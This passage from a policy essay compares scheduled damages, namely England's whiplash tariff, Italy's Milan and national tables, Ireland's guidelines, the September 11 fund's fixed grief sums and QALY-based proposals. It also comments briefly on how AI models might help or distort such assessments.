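| Over 18, up to 24 months | £4,215 | £4,830 | £4,975 |

The tariff makes drivers' awards consistent with one another but not with awards to other people who have the same injury. A driver whose strained back hurts for 17 months receives £3,445, or £3,550 if the crash also caused some minor anxiety. A medical report gives the duration, which determines the band. The tariff doesn't cover a shopper who strains her back in the same way by slipping on a wet floor, so her lawyer would turn to the Guidelines and the £5,750 to £10,420 bracket.

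Within a band, the intensity of the pain makes almost no difference. Eight months of constant pain and eight months of occasional stiffness are both worth £965, though a court can add up to 20 per cent in exceptional cases, bringing the award to £1,158. Between bands, one day can make a large difference. An injury that lasts exactly a year is worth £1,510, and one that lasts a day longer is worth £2,335, or 55 per cent more. Since the duration is often a doctor's forecast, the medical report reintroduces some of the noise that the tariff removes from the judge's decision.

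The tariff also cut awards sharply. In *Hassam and another v Rabot and another*, the UK Supreme Court compared the original 2021 tariff with the Guidelines of the time. For the shortest injuries, the sum fell by about 90 per cent, from £2,450 to £240. The smallest reduction was for injuries lasting 18 to 24 months, where £4,215 replaced a bracket of £4,350 to £7,890.

Ministers left the 2021 sums unchanged for four years. *Parliamentary process for updated whiplash tariff*, a briefing by the defence law firm Keoghs, explains that the 2025 increase of about 15 per cent was meant to cover inflation since May 2021 and leave a buffer for the next three years. In Hansard's *Tuesday 6th May 2025* (2025), Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister who presented the change in the House of Lords, called it an inflationary uplift. The government therefore adjusted the tariff for prices without reopening the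 2021 decision about its level. The next review is due in 2027. According to Pump Court Chambers' *Latest whiplash regulations effective from 31 May 2025*, claimants' lawyers widely agree that the sums are still far too low.

### One crash, two price lists

Many people who strain their necks in a crash also hurt something else. Suppose the driver with the 17-month back strain also bruised a knee, and that a court would award £2,000 for the knee alone. The tariff covers the back and the ordinary law covers the knee. Either injury alone would have stopped the driver from playing football that winter, so adding the two sums would pay for the lost football twice.

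The Supreme Court answered this question in *Hassam v Rabot* in March 2024. 39 Essex Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Hassam v Rabot [2024] UKSC 1* (2024) sets out the method. The judge adds the two sums, which gives £5,445, and then deducts an amount for the overlap. This amount comes out of the award for the knee, because Parliament fixed the tariff sum and the judge may not reduce it. If the overlap is worth £600, the driver gets £4,845.

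The total can also never be lower than the ordinary damages for the other injuries alone, according to the judgment quoted in Legal Futures' *Supreme Court rejects appeals in whiplash mixed-injuries case*. Suppose the knee was worth £6,000 and the whiplash £275. Deducting £400 for overlap would leave £5,875, so the total is raised to £6,000 and the driver receives nothing extra for the whiplash.

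Lord Burrows, who gave the judgment, said that the sums in the two test cases were small but that the decision could affect many thousands of claims. It mattered which list the overlap came from mainly because the tariff pays much less for pain than the ordinary law does.

### How the Milan tables work

Italian law requires judges to set these damages by "equity", meaning a fair assessment of the individual case. Courts used to do this in different ways, and several drew up their own tables. The most influential are the *Tabelle milanesi* of the Osservatorio sulla Giustizia civile di Milano, a working group of judges, lawyers and academics. The latest edition is from 2024.

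A doctor first expresses the lasting injury as a percentage of the person's physical and mental integrity. The table then gives a value in euros for each percentage point, and the basic award is

*d* × *p* × (1 + *s*) × *a*

where *d* is the degree of disability, *p* the value of a point at that degree, *s* an addition for inner suffering and *a* a reduction for age.

Complete loss of sight in one eye counts as 28 per cent disability. At that degree, each percentage point is worth €4,767.63 in the Milan tables, and 44 per cent is added for suffering. The age factor for a twenty-year-old is 0.905, so the award is 28 × €4,767.63 × 1.44 × 0.905, or €173,969. At this degree of disability, a judge can add up to 31 per cent for something unusual about the victim, which would bring the award to about €227,900. The working group's example is an amateur pianist with an injured finger.

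The value of each point rises with the degree of disability. A twenty-year-old with a 10 per cent disability gets €29,789 and one with a 50 per cent disability gets €502,397, almost seventeen times as much for five times the disability. The age factor is 1 for a one-year-old and falls with age, since an older person will probably live with the injury for fewer years. The whiplash tariff is based on how long the injury lasts, while the Milan formula uses the victim's disability and age and allows some adjustment for other circumstances.

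The working group took its values from the judgments of the Milan courts. Before 2009, judges added between 25 and 50 per cent for suffering as a separate item. They stayed near the top of that range for injuries of 10 per cent and above, so the group built this habit into the table as a recommendation to judges, with an addition that rises from 26 to 50 per cent. In 2011, the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court for civil cases, made the Milan figures the general test of a fair award across the country, partly because so many courts already used them.

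The group insists that judges who use the table must still give reasons. It also says that the figures summarise cases of carelessness, so a judge should depart from them for the victim of a robbery or a sexual assault, whose suffering is usually greater. But some judges had been copying the final total without explaining what harm they had found. In 2020 the group redesigned the table to show bodily harm and suffering as separate amounts, hoping to discourage this. An AI model that produces both the number and a plausible paragraph of reasons would make such copying even easier.

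### The national table of 2025

Parliament called for an official table in 2005, but the government took twenty years to produce one. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente della Repubblica 13 gennaio 2025, n. 12* (2025) created a single national table, in force from 5 March 2025, for disabilities of 10 to 100 per cent from road accidents and medical treatment. The table doesn't cover deaths, so courts still use the Milan or Rome tables to value a family's grief.

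The arithmetic is nearly the same as in Milan, but here the judge chooses whether the suffering was absent, minimal, medium or maximum, while the Milan table presumes an average amount for each degree of disability. *TUN* (Spera, 2025) calculates the damages for the lost eye under both systems.

| Loss of one eye at age 20 | Bodily harm | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan table, 2024 | €120,812 | €53,157 | €173,969 |
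| National table, medium suffering | €123,901 | €48,322 | €172,223 |
| National table, maximum suffering | €123,901 | €54,517 | €178,418 |

The totals are within 4 per cent of one another, but the gaps are larger for other injuries. The national table generally pays more than Milan for disabilities of 10 to 36 per cent and above 82 per cent, and less in between. It also pays about €60 less for each day of total temporary disability. *Claims Focus* (2025), an analysis by the reinsurer Gen Re, puts the effect of these daily sums at €20,000 to €25,000 in very serious cases. Milan allows a personal adjustment of up to 49 per cent at the lower end of the scale and 25 per cent at the upper end, while the national cap is 30 per cent throughout. Milan judges could exceed their cap in exceptional cases, but the law behind the national table treats its total as exhaustive, which appears to rule that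 out.

The decree covers only accidents after it came into force, and judges disagreed about how to handle earlier ones. A Milan court asked the Corte di Cassazione for guidance in the case of Stefano Gilardi, who was injured by a car in 2021. Gilardi claimed a 35 per cent disability, and the court calculated that the Milan table would give him €21,529.50 more than the national one. The national table gives less for each day a person is unable to function at all, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

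In April 2026 the Corte di Cassazione (2026) decided that judges should normally use the national table for older accidents too, and even for injuries with different causes. They may depart from it only if they explain what is highly unusual about the case. The judges reasoned that equal treatment depends on the method of calculation rather than the amount it produces, and that a table with the authority of law has a stronger claim to be applied generally. Calvo (2026), in *Tabella unica nazionale, equità e retroattività*, doubts that such a table fits under the civil code article requiring judges to assess damages fairly.

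That reasoning applies to noise but not to bias, since a table that halved every payment would treat people just as equally. The court relied on the legislature's authority to support the fairness of the amounts.

Gilardi's case also shows that a table doesn't settle the percentage of disability. His insurer put it at 25 per cent, while he put it at 35. For a twenty-year-old, the Milan table gives €140,648 at 25 per cent and €266,365 at 35 per cent. A ten-point disagreement between two medical experts is not extraordinary, yet it nearly doubles the award, while the choice between the two tables often changes it by a few per cent. The judge Marco Rossetti, whom Spera quotes, has argued that it is absurd to price a point of disability without settling how doctors are to count the points. The government did this when it introduced the national table without an official list of percentages for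 serious injuries. An AI model would add little if it only looked up Italian awards, but it would have far more influence if it estimated the percentage from a medical file, where its errors would also be harder to notice.

### Ireland's judges write a tariff

Irish judges adopted their own Personal Injuries Guidelines in 2021 to replace an older book of figures that reflected past settlements and awards. The guidelines set much lower compensation ranges for minor injuries. The state board that assesses most injury claims reported that its average award fell by around 40 per cent soon afterwards, and at first claimants accepted a smaller share of its assessments.

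Bridget Delaney, who had fractured her ankle on a public footpath before the change, was one of those who objected. The board offered her €3,000 under the new guidelines, but her lawyers had expected €18,000 to €34,000 under the old book. In 2024 the Irish Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not constitutionally give judges the power to make binding guidelines of this kind, but upheld these because Parliament had since endorsed them in legislation.

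Kennedys' *Personal Injury Brief* (2025) reports that the Irish judges' own council proposed raising the figures by 16.7 per cent to reflect inflation. In July 2025 the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, declined to put the increase to Parliament, amid concern about the cost of insurance. Awards therefore stayed at the levels set in 2021, and inflation reduced their real value without anyone having to vote for a cut.

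### Do schedules deliver?

Supporters of published schedules promise more consistent awards, quicker settlements and fewer court cases. The evidence is strongest on consistency, though much of that follows from the schedules' design. Once a doctor has estimated how long the injury will last, two English drivers with the same whiplash get the same sum, because the judge has almost nothing left to decide. A single table also removes the reason for lawyers to shop around for the most generous court. The Corte di Cassazione complained in 2011 that when every court had its own method, lawyers shopped around in this way and a victim's prospects depended largely on chance.

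The evidence on speed and litigation is much thinner. Gen Re, which has money at stake, expects the national table to reduce disputes and speed up payment in simpler cases, but concedes that the table's effects could not be judged until at least 2026. The English experience gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 members of Parliament criticised long delays in the online service that handles tariff claims. Each of the three new schedules also led to a case in its country's highest court within about three years of taking effect. A schedule may well reduce argument over the sum in each claim, but the court cases were about where the schedule applied or who had the power to make it, and thousands of ordinary claims depended on the answers.

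How a table affects the level of awards depends on who writes it. The Milan group started from existing judgments and raised its figures by 16.2 per cent in 2024 to match three years of inflation. Its members include lawyers for victims and for insurers, so neither side could easily push the figures far. Governments have tended to set lower figures, at least for minor injuries. Italian law sets its own rates for disabilities below 10 per cent after road accidents. In early 2025 the first percentage point of disability was worth €947.30 under those rates and €1,393.28 under the Milan table. Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the statutory system in 2014, reasoning that a victim's interest in full compensation must be weighed against the public's interest in affordable premiums.

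That trade-off is legitimate, because everyone who buys motor insurance pays for these awards and a legislature can reasonably decide how much they should pay. But a £240 award then partly reflects a decision about premiums, so a court misleads when it describes the award as compensation for three months of pain. A model trained on recent English awards would assign whiplash a very low value, and the sums alone would not show that ministers had chosen the figure to save money.

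Another objection is that tables ignore what an injury means to a particular person. This objection is strongest against the whiplash tariff, which takes almost no account of the claimant's circumstances. It applies less to the Milan table, under which an injured amateur pianist, for example, can ask for more, though she has to prove her case and the table limits the increase. Defenders can fairly reply that judges without a table don't reliably detect individual suffering either. Some of what looks like attention to the claimant reflects how much money the judge thinks a given amount of pain is worth.

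Despite this objection, publication lets anyone check a table for mistakes. Spera checked the rival table that judges in Rome use and found that its maximum addition for suffering dropped by about €50,000 when the disability rose from 50 to 51 per cent. Between 76 and 99 per cent, its minimum values were higher than its maximum ones. Spera coordinates the group behind the Milan tables and so is not a neutral critic, but other lawyers can repeat the arithmetic. Nobody could have found such an error in the unexplained awards of a hundred separate judges. A model with its conversion rate encoded in billions of parameters would be almost as hard to check, unless somebody systematically tested it with cases that differ by a single point.

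## Grief: fixed sums for bereavement and the September 11 fund

A schedule for injuries starts from something a doctor can assess, such as how long a strained neck will hurt. Grief has no such starting point, and the person grieving is not the person the driver hit. If the crash had killed the forty-year-old cyclist, her husband, her two children, a brother she phoned every Sunday and a mother she had not spoken to in years would all have lost her. A court that awards money for grief has to decide which of them to pay before it can decide how much, and most of the evidence about who was close to her comes from people who stand to gain from it.

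For a long time common-law courts avoided valuing grief by awarding nothing for it. Families could not sue over a death until nineteenth-century statutes let them recover lost financial support, and in 1852 an English court held that the first of these statutes did not cover mental suffering. Posner and Sunstein (2004) show in *Dollars and Death* how much of this approach survives in American law. Under the formal rules of most states, if someone with no income, spouse or dependants dies without pain, the wrongdoer should owe little more than the cost of the funeral.

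### One sum for every death

Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001. Families who claimed from it gave up the right to sue the airlines. The Attorney General appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, as special master. He had the power to set every award, and his decisions could not be appealed to a court. In 33 months, the fund paid just over $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured.

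The statute told Feinberg to add economic and noneconomic losses, subtract life insurance and similar payments, and consider each claimant's individual circumstances. Economic loss depended mainly on what the victim would have earned, so a stockbroker's family was usually entitled to more than a firefighter's. For noneconomic loss, Feinberg and the Department of Justice presumed the same amount for everyone:

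$250,000 + $100,000 × (spouse and number of dependants)

A widow with two small children would get $550,000 under this formula. The first part compensated for the victim's own suffering, and the second was for the survivors, though it also covered part of the value of the victim's work around the home.

The $250,000 figure came from the death benefits that the federal government already paid for soldiers, police officers and firefighters killed on duty. Officials first set the addition for each survivor at $50,000, then doubled it after meeting families. The Department of Justice's final rules, *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002), concede that the choice of a figure is "inherently subjective".

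Officials had also received thousands of public comments, many about whose suffering was worse. One man argued that he deserved more because he had spoken to his wife after a plane hit her building and before she died. A widow answered that she had suffered at least as much, because she never had the chance to say goodbye. A father wanted a separate category for people trapped above the point of impact, as his son had been. Some people thought emergency workers should receive more because they had died saving others, and some thought they should receive less because they had known the risks of the job.

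More evidence would not have settled these arguments, because the widower and the widow could have agreed on every fact about the phone call and still disagreed about how a last conversation affects grief. Feinberg did not want to "play Solomon" by valuing lives one at a time, and he thought families needed some consistency between awards.

He also had little evidence about the victims' own suffering. According to *Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, some victims spent many minutes as hostages or trapped in a burning building while others died within seconds, and in most cases nobody knows exactly what happened.

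Families could ask for a hearing and argue that their case was extraordinary. The fund raised the noneconomic sum in 75 death claims, fewer than 3 per cent of the total. These included cases where a family had lost several members, children were left with no parents, the victim was pregnant, or the victim died of burns days or months later.

Feinberg did compare the suffering of people who survived. Their noneconomic awards ranged from $500 to $6 million, and staff grouped similar injuries so that people who had them received similar sums. Only 4 per cent of these awards exceeded the $250,000 presumed for a death. Treating injuries and deaths differently is defensible, because doctors can examine a burn and estimate how long it will hurt.

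### Where the equality stopped

The formula still ranked bereavements, but by legal status instead of feeling. Tax rules determined who was a dependant. A victim's mother did not count if she had earned more than $2,900 in 2000, even from a part-time job, and neither did a fiancée with her own income. The noneconomic award was therefore $250,000 for a single man of 25 and $650,000 for a victim who left a spouse and three children. Some people complained that the rules took too little account of victims who had died childless.

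Susan Blomberg, whose child had died leaving a spouse and children, was not due any money but went to meetings about the fund anyway. "You can't compare grief, because nobody can get inside you," she said in Time's *What Is A Life Worth?* Her remark supports Feinberg's refusal to compare one widow with another. It also counts against a rule that gave $100,000 to each widow and nothing to her husband's mother.

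Some disputes were about a person's relationship to the victim. In a speech published as *Negotiating the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (Feinberg 2005), Feinberg described fiancées who said the wedding was weeks away and parents who said their son had been about to call it off. He could not tell who was right, so he tried to mediate. He recounted that one victim's parents refused to give a fiancée $300,000 but became willing to consider it when he offered to add that amount to the award. Where mediation failed, he followed the inheritance and injury law of the victim's home state.

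Others objected that the sums were too low. One comment in the September 11 Digital Archive compared the $400,000 that a widow with two children would have received under the first version of the rules with the $5 million in noneconomic damages awarded to a spouse after the Lockerbie bombing.

### What Feinberg concluded

Although the payments for suffering were equal, total awards varied, reaching as much as $7.1 million, and the differences caused bitterness. Firefighters' widows asked why they were receiving less than stockbrokers' widows when their own husbands had died as heroes. In *Imperfect Calculus for the Value of Lives* (July 2004), Feinberg wrote that it was a close call whether everyone should have received the same total. He suggested that the best compromise was perhaps three or four tiers based on income.

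In the final report he went further and favoured a single total for every death, with no separate calculation of lost earnings. He argued that claims would be quicker to process, nobody would have to guess how a victim's career would have gone, and families would have less reason to feel that the government had undervalued someone they loved. He accepted that critics could call this "rough justice", since the same sum means more to a waiter's family than to a banker's. He left the amount open, but thought families should keep their right to sue if Congress chose an amount near $250,000.

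Feinberg personally held more than 900 hearings, so his account of the resentment deserves weight, but there was no similar fund with equal totals to compare his with. The 97 per cent participation rate among eligible families is weaker evidence for his approach than it seems, because Congress had capped what they could win in court and the alternative was years of litigation.

The sums have long outlasted the original fund. Congress reopened it in 2011 for rescue workers and others who had become ill, and people can claim until 2090. *Determination of presumed noneconomic losses for death* (2016), the version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations in force in February 2026, still gives $250,000 and $100,000. American prices have risen by about 80% since 2002, so a family bereaved today receives a little over half as much in real terms.

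### England, Scotland and New York

England and Wales paid nothing for grief until Parliament introduced a fixed sum in 1982. The sum was £10,000 in 2007, and ministers set it at £15,120 for deaths from May 2020. That is about three times what the whiplash tariff pays for a neck injury lasting 18 to 24 months. There is one payment per death, so two parents who both claim have to share it.

Only three groups can claim: the husband, wife or civil partner of the person who died, a partner who had lived with them for at least two years, and the parents of an unmarried child under 18. Unmarried partners became eligible only in 2020, after the Court of Appeal found that excluding them breached their human rights. Neither a child who loses a parent nor the parents of a student who dies at 19 get anything for grief. If the cyclist had died in England, her husband would receive £15,120 however happy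 the marriage was, and her children and brother would receive no bereavement damages.

Scottish law lets each close relative, including siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, claim separately for grief, for distress at the victim's suffering before death, and for the loss of the victim's company and guidance. A judge or civil jury sets each sum according to the relationship. In *McGee v RJK Building Services* (2013), the judge awarded £80,000 to a widow and smaller sums to other relatives. A devoted brother can therefore claim for his grief in Scotland, though not in England, but the court has to hear evidence of how close he was to the victim.

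Scottish juries used to choose these sums with almost no guidance, and they often awarded far more than judges did. In *Hamilton v Ferguson Transport* (2012), the appeal court told trial judges to suggest a range to the jury as a deliberate anchor, though the jury remains free to depart from it.

In New York, families still cannot recover damages for grief when they sue over a death. New York NOW's *Hochul Vetoes Grieving Families Act for a Third Time* describes the state as one of only two that limit these claims to economic loss. A widow whose husband died in the World Trade Center could receive $100,000 from the federal fund, but state law would have given her nothing for her grief if a careless surgeon had killed him.

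New York's legislature has passed a Grieving Families Act four times, and Governor Kathy Hochul has vetoed it each time. She rejected the first bill in January 2023, supporting its aim but objecting that legislators had not properly studied its economic effects, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Vetoes Grieving Families Act in the 11th Hour*. She vetoed the second that December, citing higher insurance premiums and the finances of public hospitals, as Khan reported in *New York governor vetoes change to wrongful death statute* (2023).

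Supporters then narrowed the bill, limiting who could claim and how much they could recover. According to NY1's *Hochul vetoes Grieving Families Act for a third time* (2024), opponents cited an estimate by the actuarial firm Milliman that even this version would raise medical liability premiums by 40 per cent, but supporters disputed the estimate. Hochul vetoed the fourth bill on 5 December 2025, again because of the cost. JTNY Law (2026), a Long Island firm that advises bereaved families, wrote in June that New York still measured their loss by the dead person's "pay stubs".

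The governor's stated objections concern who would pay, not whether grief deserves money. An English-style fixed sum would make the cost much easier to predict, but it would exclude some of the relatives the bills were meant to help.

### The income that would offset a death

The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee proposed a way to calculate damages for grief without asking anyone to put a price on it. Surveys can show how much lower people's well-being is after a bereavement and how much higher it is when they have more money. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the income that would, on average, offset the loss.

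They used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed more than 10,000 adults every year. In some years it asked people to name any important recent event in their lives, and about 6 per cent mentioned a death. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Death and the Calculation of Hedonic Damages*, had more than 2,000 bereavements to work with. They measured well-being with a 12-point scale of mental distress and a 7-point scale of life satisfaction. In simplified form, their regression is

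well-being = *a* + *b* × income − *d* × bereavement + other factors

where *b* is the gain from an extra pound of income and *d* is the loss from a particular kind of death. The compensating income is *d* / *b*. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a partner lowers life satisfaction by half a point and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.005 points. The bereaved partner would then need another £100,000 a year.

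In *Death, Happiness, and the Calculation of Compensatory Damages*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) found the greatest loss after the death of a spouse, followed by a child and then a parent. Their own summary, *A New Approach to Awarding Compensation in Courts* (Powdthavee and Oswald 2007), gave £114,000 for a partner, £89,000 a year for a child and about £16,000 for a sibling. The English bereavement payment at the time was a single sum of £10,000.

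These figures are large mainly because the calculation divides by the effect of income on happiness, which seems to be small. Economists broadly agree that extra income raises happiness only slightly. A modest change in the estimate of *b* can therefore change the award greatly. The change is greater if an extra pound matters less to richer people, as most economists assume. The table shows both cases for a mourner who earns £20,000 a year, starting from the invented £100,000.

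| Estimated effect of income | Extra income needed if every pound counts equally | Extra income needed if equal percentage rises count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | £200,000 | £700,000 |
| As first estimated | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Twice as large | £50,000 | £29,000 |

In the last column, the first estimate means income must rise sixfold to offset the death. If money has only half the estimated effect, income must rise sixfold and then sixfold again, to 36 times its original level.

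Nobody has a firm estimate of *b*. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, which would make the effect of money look larger than it is, while errors in reported income would make it look smaller. Oswald and Powdthavee suggested a statistical correction for the first problem. They also considered whether bereavement changes how much a person benefits from money, in which case a single value of *b* would not apply to everyone.

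Their own figures were unstable. In May 2007 they had put the loss of a partner at £312,000 a year, a child at £126,000 and a sibling at £1,000. By October, using the same survey, they had cut the figure for a partner by almost two-thirds and raised the figure for a sibling sixteenfold. In the simple formula, a change in the estimate of *b* alone would have moved every figure in the same proportion, so something else in the calculation must have changed as well.

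People mentioned a death in response to the survey question only if it stood out to them, so someone who barely knew a brother may not have mentioned losing him. The results may therefore describe the more painful bereavements in each category better than the typical ones.

A court that wanted to pay a lump sum would also have to decide how many years of lost well-being to count. The legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argue that people adapt to misfortune so well that the case for such damages largely disappears. Oswald and Powdthavee doubt that recovery is always complete, and their earlier work on disability gives some support to that doubt.

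In the October 2007 version of their paper, Oswald and Powdthavee say that the amounts are illustrative and that their contribution is methodological. They also admit that the theory has "an inhuman sound", since someone who received the correct sum would be indifferent to whether the person they loved had lived or died. For anyone who agrees with Raz about companionship and money, a better estimate of *b* would not remove the problem.

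### A commission for losses

Posner and Sunstein calculated a figure for grief in a similar way. They took an estimate that a widowed person would need an extra $100,000 a year to be as happy as an otherwise similar married person, and assumed the gap would last five years, until remarriage or the natural end of the marriage. That gives $500,000, or closer to $400,000 after discounting, because some of the money would otherwise arrive later. If the gap lasted ten years, the undiscounted sum would double.

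They stress that the figure is crude and does not quite measure grief. It also does not independently support the British results, because Oswald co-wrote the study behind the $100,000. But they think it compares well with the alternatives. Federal agencies that weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules usually count survivors' grief as zero, while jurors tend to overestimate how long distress lasts.

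The wider argument in *Dollars and Death* partly conflicts with Feinberg's. Posner and Sunstein want compensation for death to reflect individual losses where the law can measure them at reasonable cost. With a perfect "hedometer", an imaginary device that measures each person's loss of welfare, courts could give every family exactly the right amount. Without such a device, Posner and Sunstein accept a good deal of uniformity. They suggest that a federal commission publish recommended values for grief, the loss of a spouse and other harms, which courts could treat as purely advisory.

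The British survey shows why an AI model would not work as a hedometer. A model could estimate average changes in well-being from far more data and still have no settled way to put a monetary value on them. The commission is the more useful idea, because a public body would have to publish its assumptions about income and duration, and people could argue with them.

### What a model would add, and what it would undo

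The September 11 fund's noneconomic sum takes one multiplication and one addition to calculate, and the English payment is a fixed sum, so neither amount requires an AI model. A model could help with other parts of the claims process, such as explaining the rules in a claimant's own language, finding missing records or checking who counts as a dependant. That help would matter, since Feinberg believed that contacting families directly was a large part of the fund's success, and about ten families never claimed or sued, some because they were too overwhelmed by grief to sign a form.

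Feinberg's staff raised 75 awards as exceptions. A model might also make such exceptions more consistent by searching the other files for families in the same position who had not asked for a hearing. Officials would still have to write down what made a case extraordinary, and losing both parents is a much safer criterion than having grieved more than most.

In Scotland, where the law already distinguishes between relationships, a model that showed past awards to widows or brothers would help judges suggest a range. Researchers have shown that software can also predict such sums, using awards for fatal accidents in Taiwan. In New York, an accurate prediction of the damages for grief would be zero. It would be a mistake to treat that prediction as a recommendation, because it reflects the legislature's deadlock rather than a judgement about what grief is worth.

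Using a model to rank bereavements would do harm where the law deliberately treats them alike. If a couple lost their married daughter, a model built on the 2007 survey figures would value each parent's loss at £25,000 a year less than her husband's. That figure is an average, and many parents would be right to reject it. A more accurate estimate would require evidence about the particular family, such as their messages, how often they visited and how they described their loss.

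Families brought Feinberg photograph albums and videos, and one man insisted on playing a recording of his wife's last emergency call, even though the sum for suffering was almost always fixed. If a model had scored such material to set the award, the man would have had a financial reason to play the recording, and a quieter widower would have received less money.

Keeping the equal sum and showing officials the ranking only as background would be a risky compromise, because the scores would anchor their judgment. An official who had seen a low score for one mother's grief would find it hard to disregard when she asked at a hearing to be an exception.

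## Pricing pain by quality-adjusted life years

Health economists have compared illnesses and injuries on a single scale for decades, though there is no agreed scale for comparing people's grief. The scale's unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by health, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. Health systems use QALYs to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. The legal economists Vaia Karapanou and Louis Visscher want courts to use them to set damages for pain.

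Karapanou and Visscher (2010), in *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages*, object that most schedules rely on past awards, which cannot show whether those awards were right. English judges scale their figures down from the sum for the gravest injuries, and Karapanou and Visscher see no reason why that sum should be at its present level rather than ten times higher or lower. They think QALYs can provide an independent standard, which would allow a court to look for bias as well as noise.

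### How people rate a health state

Economists find the weight of a health state by asking people what they would give up to avoid it. In a *time trade-off*, people exchange length of life for health. Someone who thinks ten years with a bad back are as good as eight years in full health gives the bad back a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. In a *standard gamble*, people choose between living with the condition and having a treatment that will either cure or kill them. Someone who would accept the treatment only if the chance of a cure were at least 80 per cent also gives the condition a weight of 0.8.

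These answers depend on a person's attitude to risk as well as on their condition. A cautious person may insist on a 95 per cent chance of a cure simply because they hate gambling with their life. Their caution raises the weight to 0.95, which makes the injury look milder and would reduce any damages based on that weight.

Researchers can't interview people about every possible injury, so they often use standard questionnaires. One of these, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each, which makes 3,125 combinations. A *value set* gives a weight to every combination.

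*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, by Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, reports the latest British set of weights, based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate weights for the remaining states. The worst state has a weight of −0.567, meaning that people considered it worse than being dead. Anxiety and depression lower the weights more than they did in the set from the 1990s. A claimant with mainly psychological injuries might therefore receive more under the new set, even with the same symptoms and under the same law.

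Patients usually fill in the questionnaire, but the weights come from members of the public, most of whom have never had the condition. The weights are also averages, so a weight of 0.8 may not match the value any particular claimant would give. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that much of the empirical research estimates mean QALYs for a whole population.

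### From a weight to a sum of money

Karapanou and Visscher turn a weight into damages with a short formula:

award = loss of weight × discounted years × money per QALY

Suppose a fifty-year-old breaks a vertebra and will have back trouble for the remaining thirty years of his life. One study of patients with such fractures found a loss of 0.20. Without discounting, he loses 0.20 × 30, or 6 QALYs. But he gets all his money now and can invest it, so the court reduces the amounts for later years. At a discount rate *r* over *n* years, the discounted years are

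(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

Discounted at 3 per cent a year, thirty years count as 19.6. The man has lost 0.20 × 19.6, or about 3.92 QALYs, and at €50,000 per QALY he receives €196,000. Karapanou and Visscher leave the first year undiscounted, which would raise the award to about €202,000.

Each input involves a value judgement, and the award is sensitive to all of them.

| Change to the example | Award | Value judgement behind the input |
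|---|---|---|
| None | €196,000 | |
| Loss of 0.10, as people who have adapted might rate it | €98,000 | Whose view of the injury counts |
| 15 years instead of 30 | €119,000 | Whether older victims should get less for the same injury |
| No discounting | €300,000 | Whether to treat pain in twenty years like a sum of money due in twenty years |
| €100,000 per QALY | €392,000 | How much other consumption people should give up for health |

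Economists disagree about how to discount future health because health is not an investment. Werner Brouwer and colleagues argue that people will put a higher monetary value on health as time passes, so health should have a lower discount rate than costs. Karapanou and Visscher chose a relatively high rate, 4 per cent, to avoid overstating the damages.

The value of a QALY is even harder to settle. Visscher and Karapanou (2015), in *Non-pecuniary losses in the economic analysis of torts*, separate figures based on a health budget from those based on what people would pay. NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, had for years used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. That range reflects what the service can afford, and Visscher and Karapanou consider such budget figures irrelevant to damages.

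A European survey project instead asked people what they would pay for small improvements in health, and its estimates were no higher than about €69,000 per QALY. Estimates based on what people accept or pay for small changes in the risk of death are often much higher, with a median of about €304,000 in one review. Using that median would raise the man's award from €196,000 to almost €1.2 million. Visscher and Karapanou chose €50,000 as a cautious figure and accept that the final choice would be political. Their health scale comes from research, but somebody has to choose how to convert it into money, much as with the curve that converted jurors' punishment ratings into dollars.

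### How the sums compare with court awards

Karapanou and Visscher compared their figures with court awards in several European countries and concluded that the awards are generally too low. The table gives some of their examples, all calculated at €50,000 per QALY and a 4 per cent discount rate.

| Injury and age of victim | Sum based on QALYs | Awards to victims of that age |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis, 25 | €439,000 | €111,630 in the Netherlands; €150,000 in Germany, where the victim was one-third to blame |
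| Amputated leg, 54 | €246,000–€297,000 | €49,937 in the Netherlands |
| Fractured vertebra with lasting problems, 30 | €225,000 | €13,500 in Germany |
| Loss of sight in one eye, 43 | €77,500 | €103,300 in Greece; €156,000 in Italy |

The gap for the fractured vertebra depends on how long the victim suffered. If the fracture healed in two years, the formula would give about €19,600, close to the German award. For the lost eye, the two southern European courts awarded more than the formula would give. The Milan tables also give higher amounts than the formula.

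Karapanou and Visscher thought an Italian court's award of €1,024,128 to a paralysed eighteen-year-old was too high. Yet they also cite studies that put people's willingness to pay at €100,000 to €150,000 per QALY, and at about €115,000 their formula would produce roughly the Italian sum. They deliberately chose a low value per QALY, which makes their view that most awards are too low safer but their criticism of the Italian court weak.

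They also claim that QALYs rank injuries better than courts do, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. Paralysis lowers the weight by 0.384, an amputated lower leg by 0.29 to 0.35 and deafness by 0.281. By these numbers, losing a lower leg is nearly as bad as being paralysed, yet the Dutch awards they report for paralysis were about twice those for losing a leg.

This is probably because the weights come from studies that used different questionnaires and patients. The amputation figures come from people with diabetes or diseased arteries, so they may not apply to a healthy cyclist who loses a leg in a crash. Using the same questionnaire and value set for every injury would make the ranking more trustworthy.

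Karapanou and Visscher suggest that claimants' lawyers could cite health research when asking for damages, or that courts could use tables of ranges based on QALYs. They do not want legislation to make the method compulsory. A judge could then adjust the figure for the victim's circumstances or for how badly the defendant behaved. Higher awards would raise insurance premiums. Karapanou and Visscher reply that insurers struggle more with unpredictable awards than with large ones, but drivers would still pay the higher premiums.

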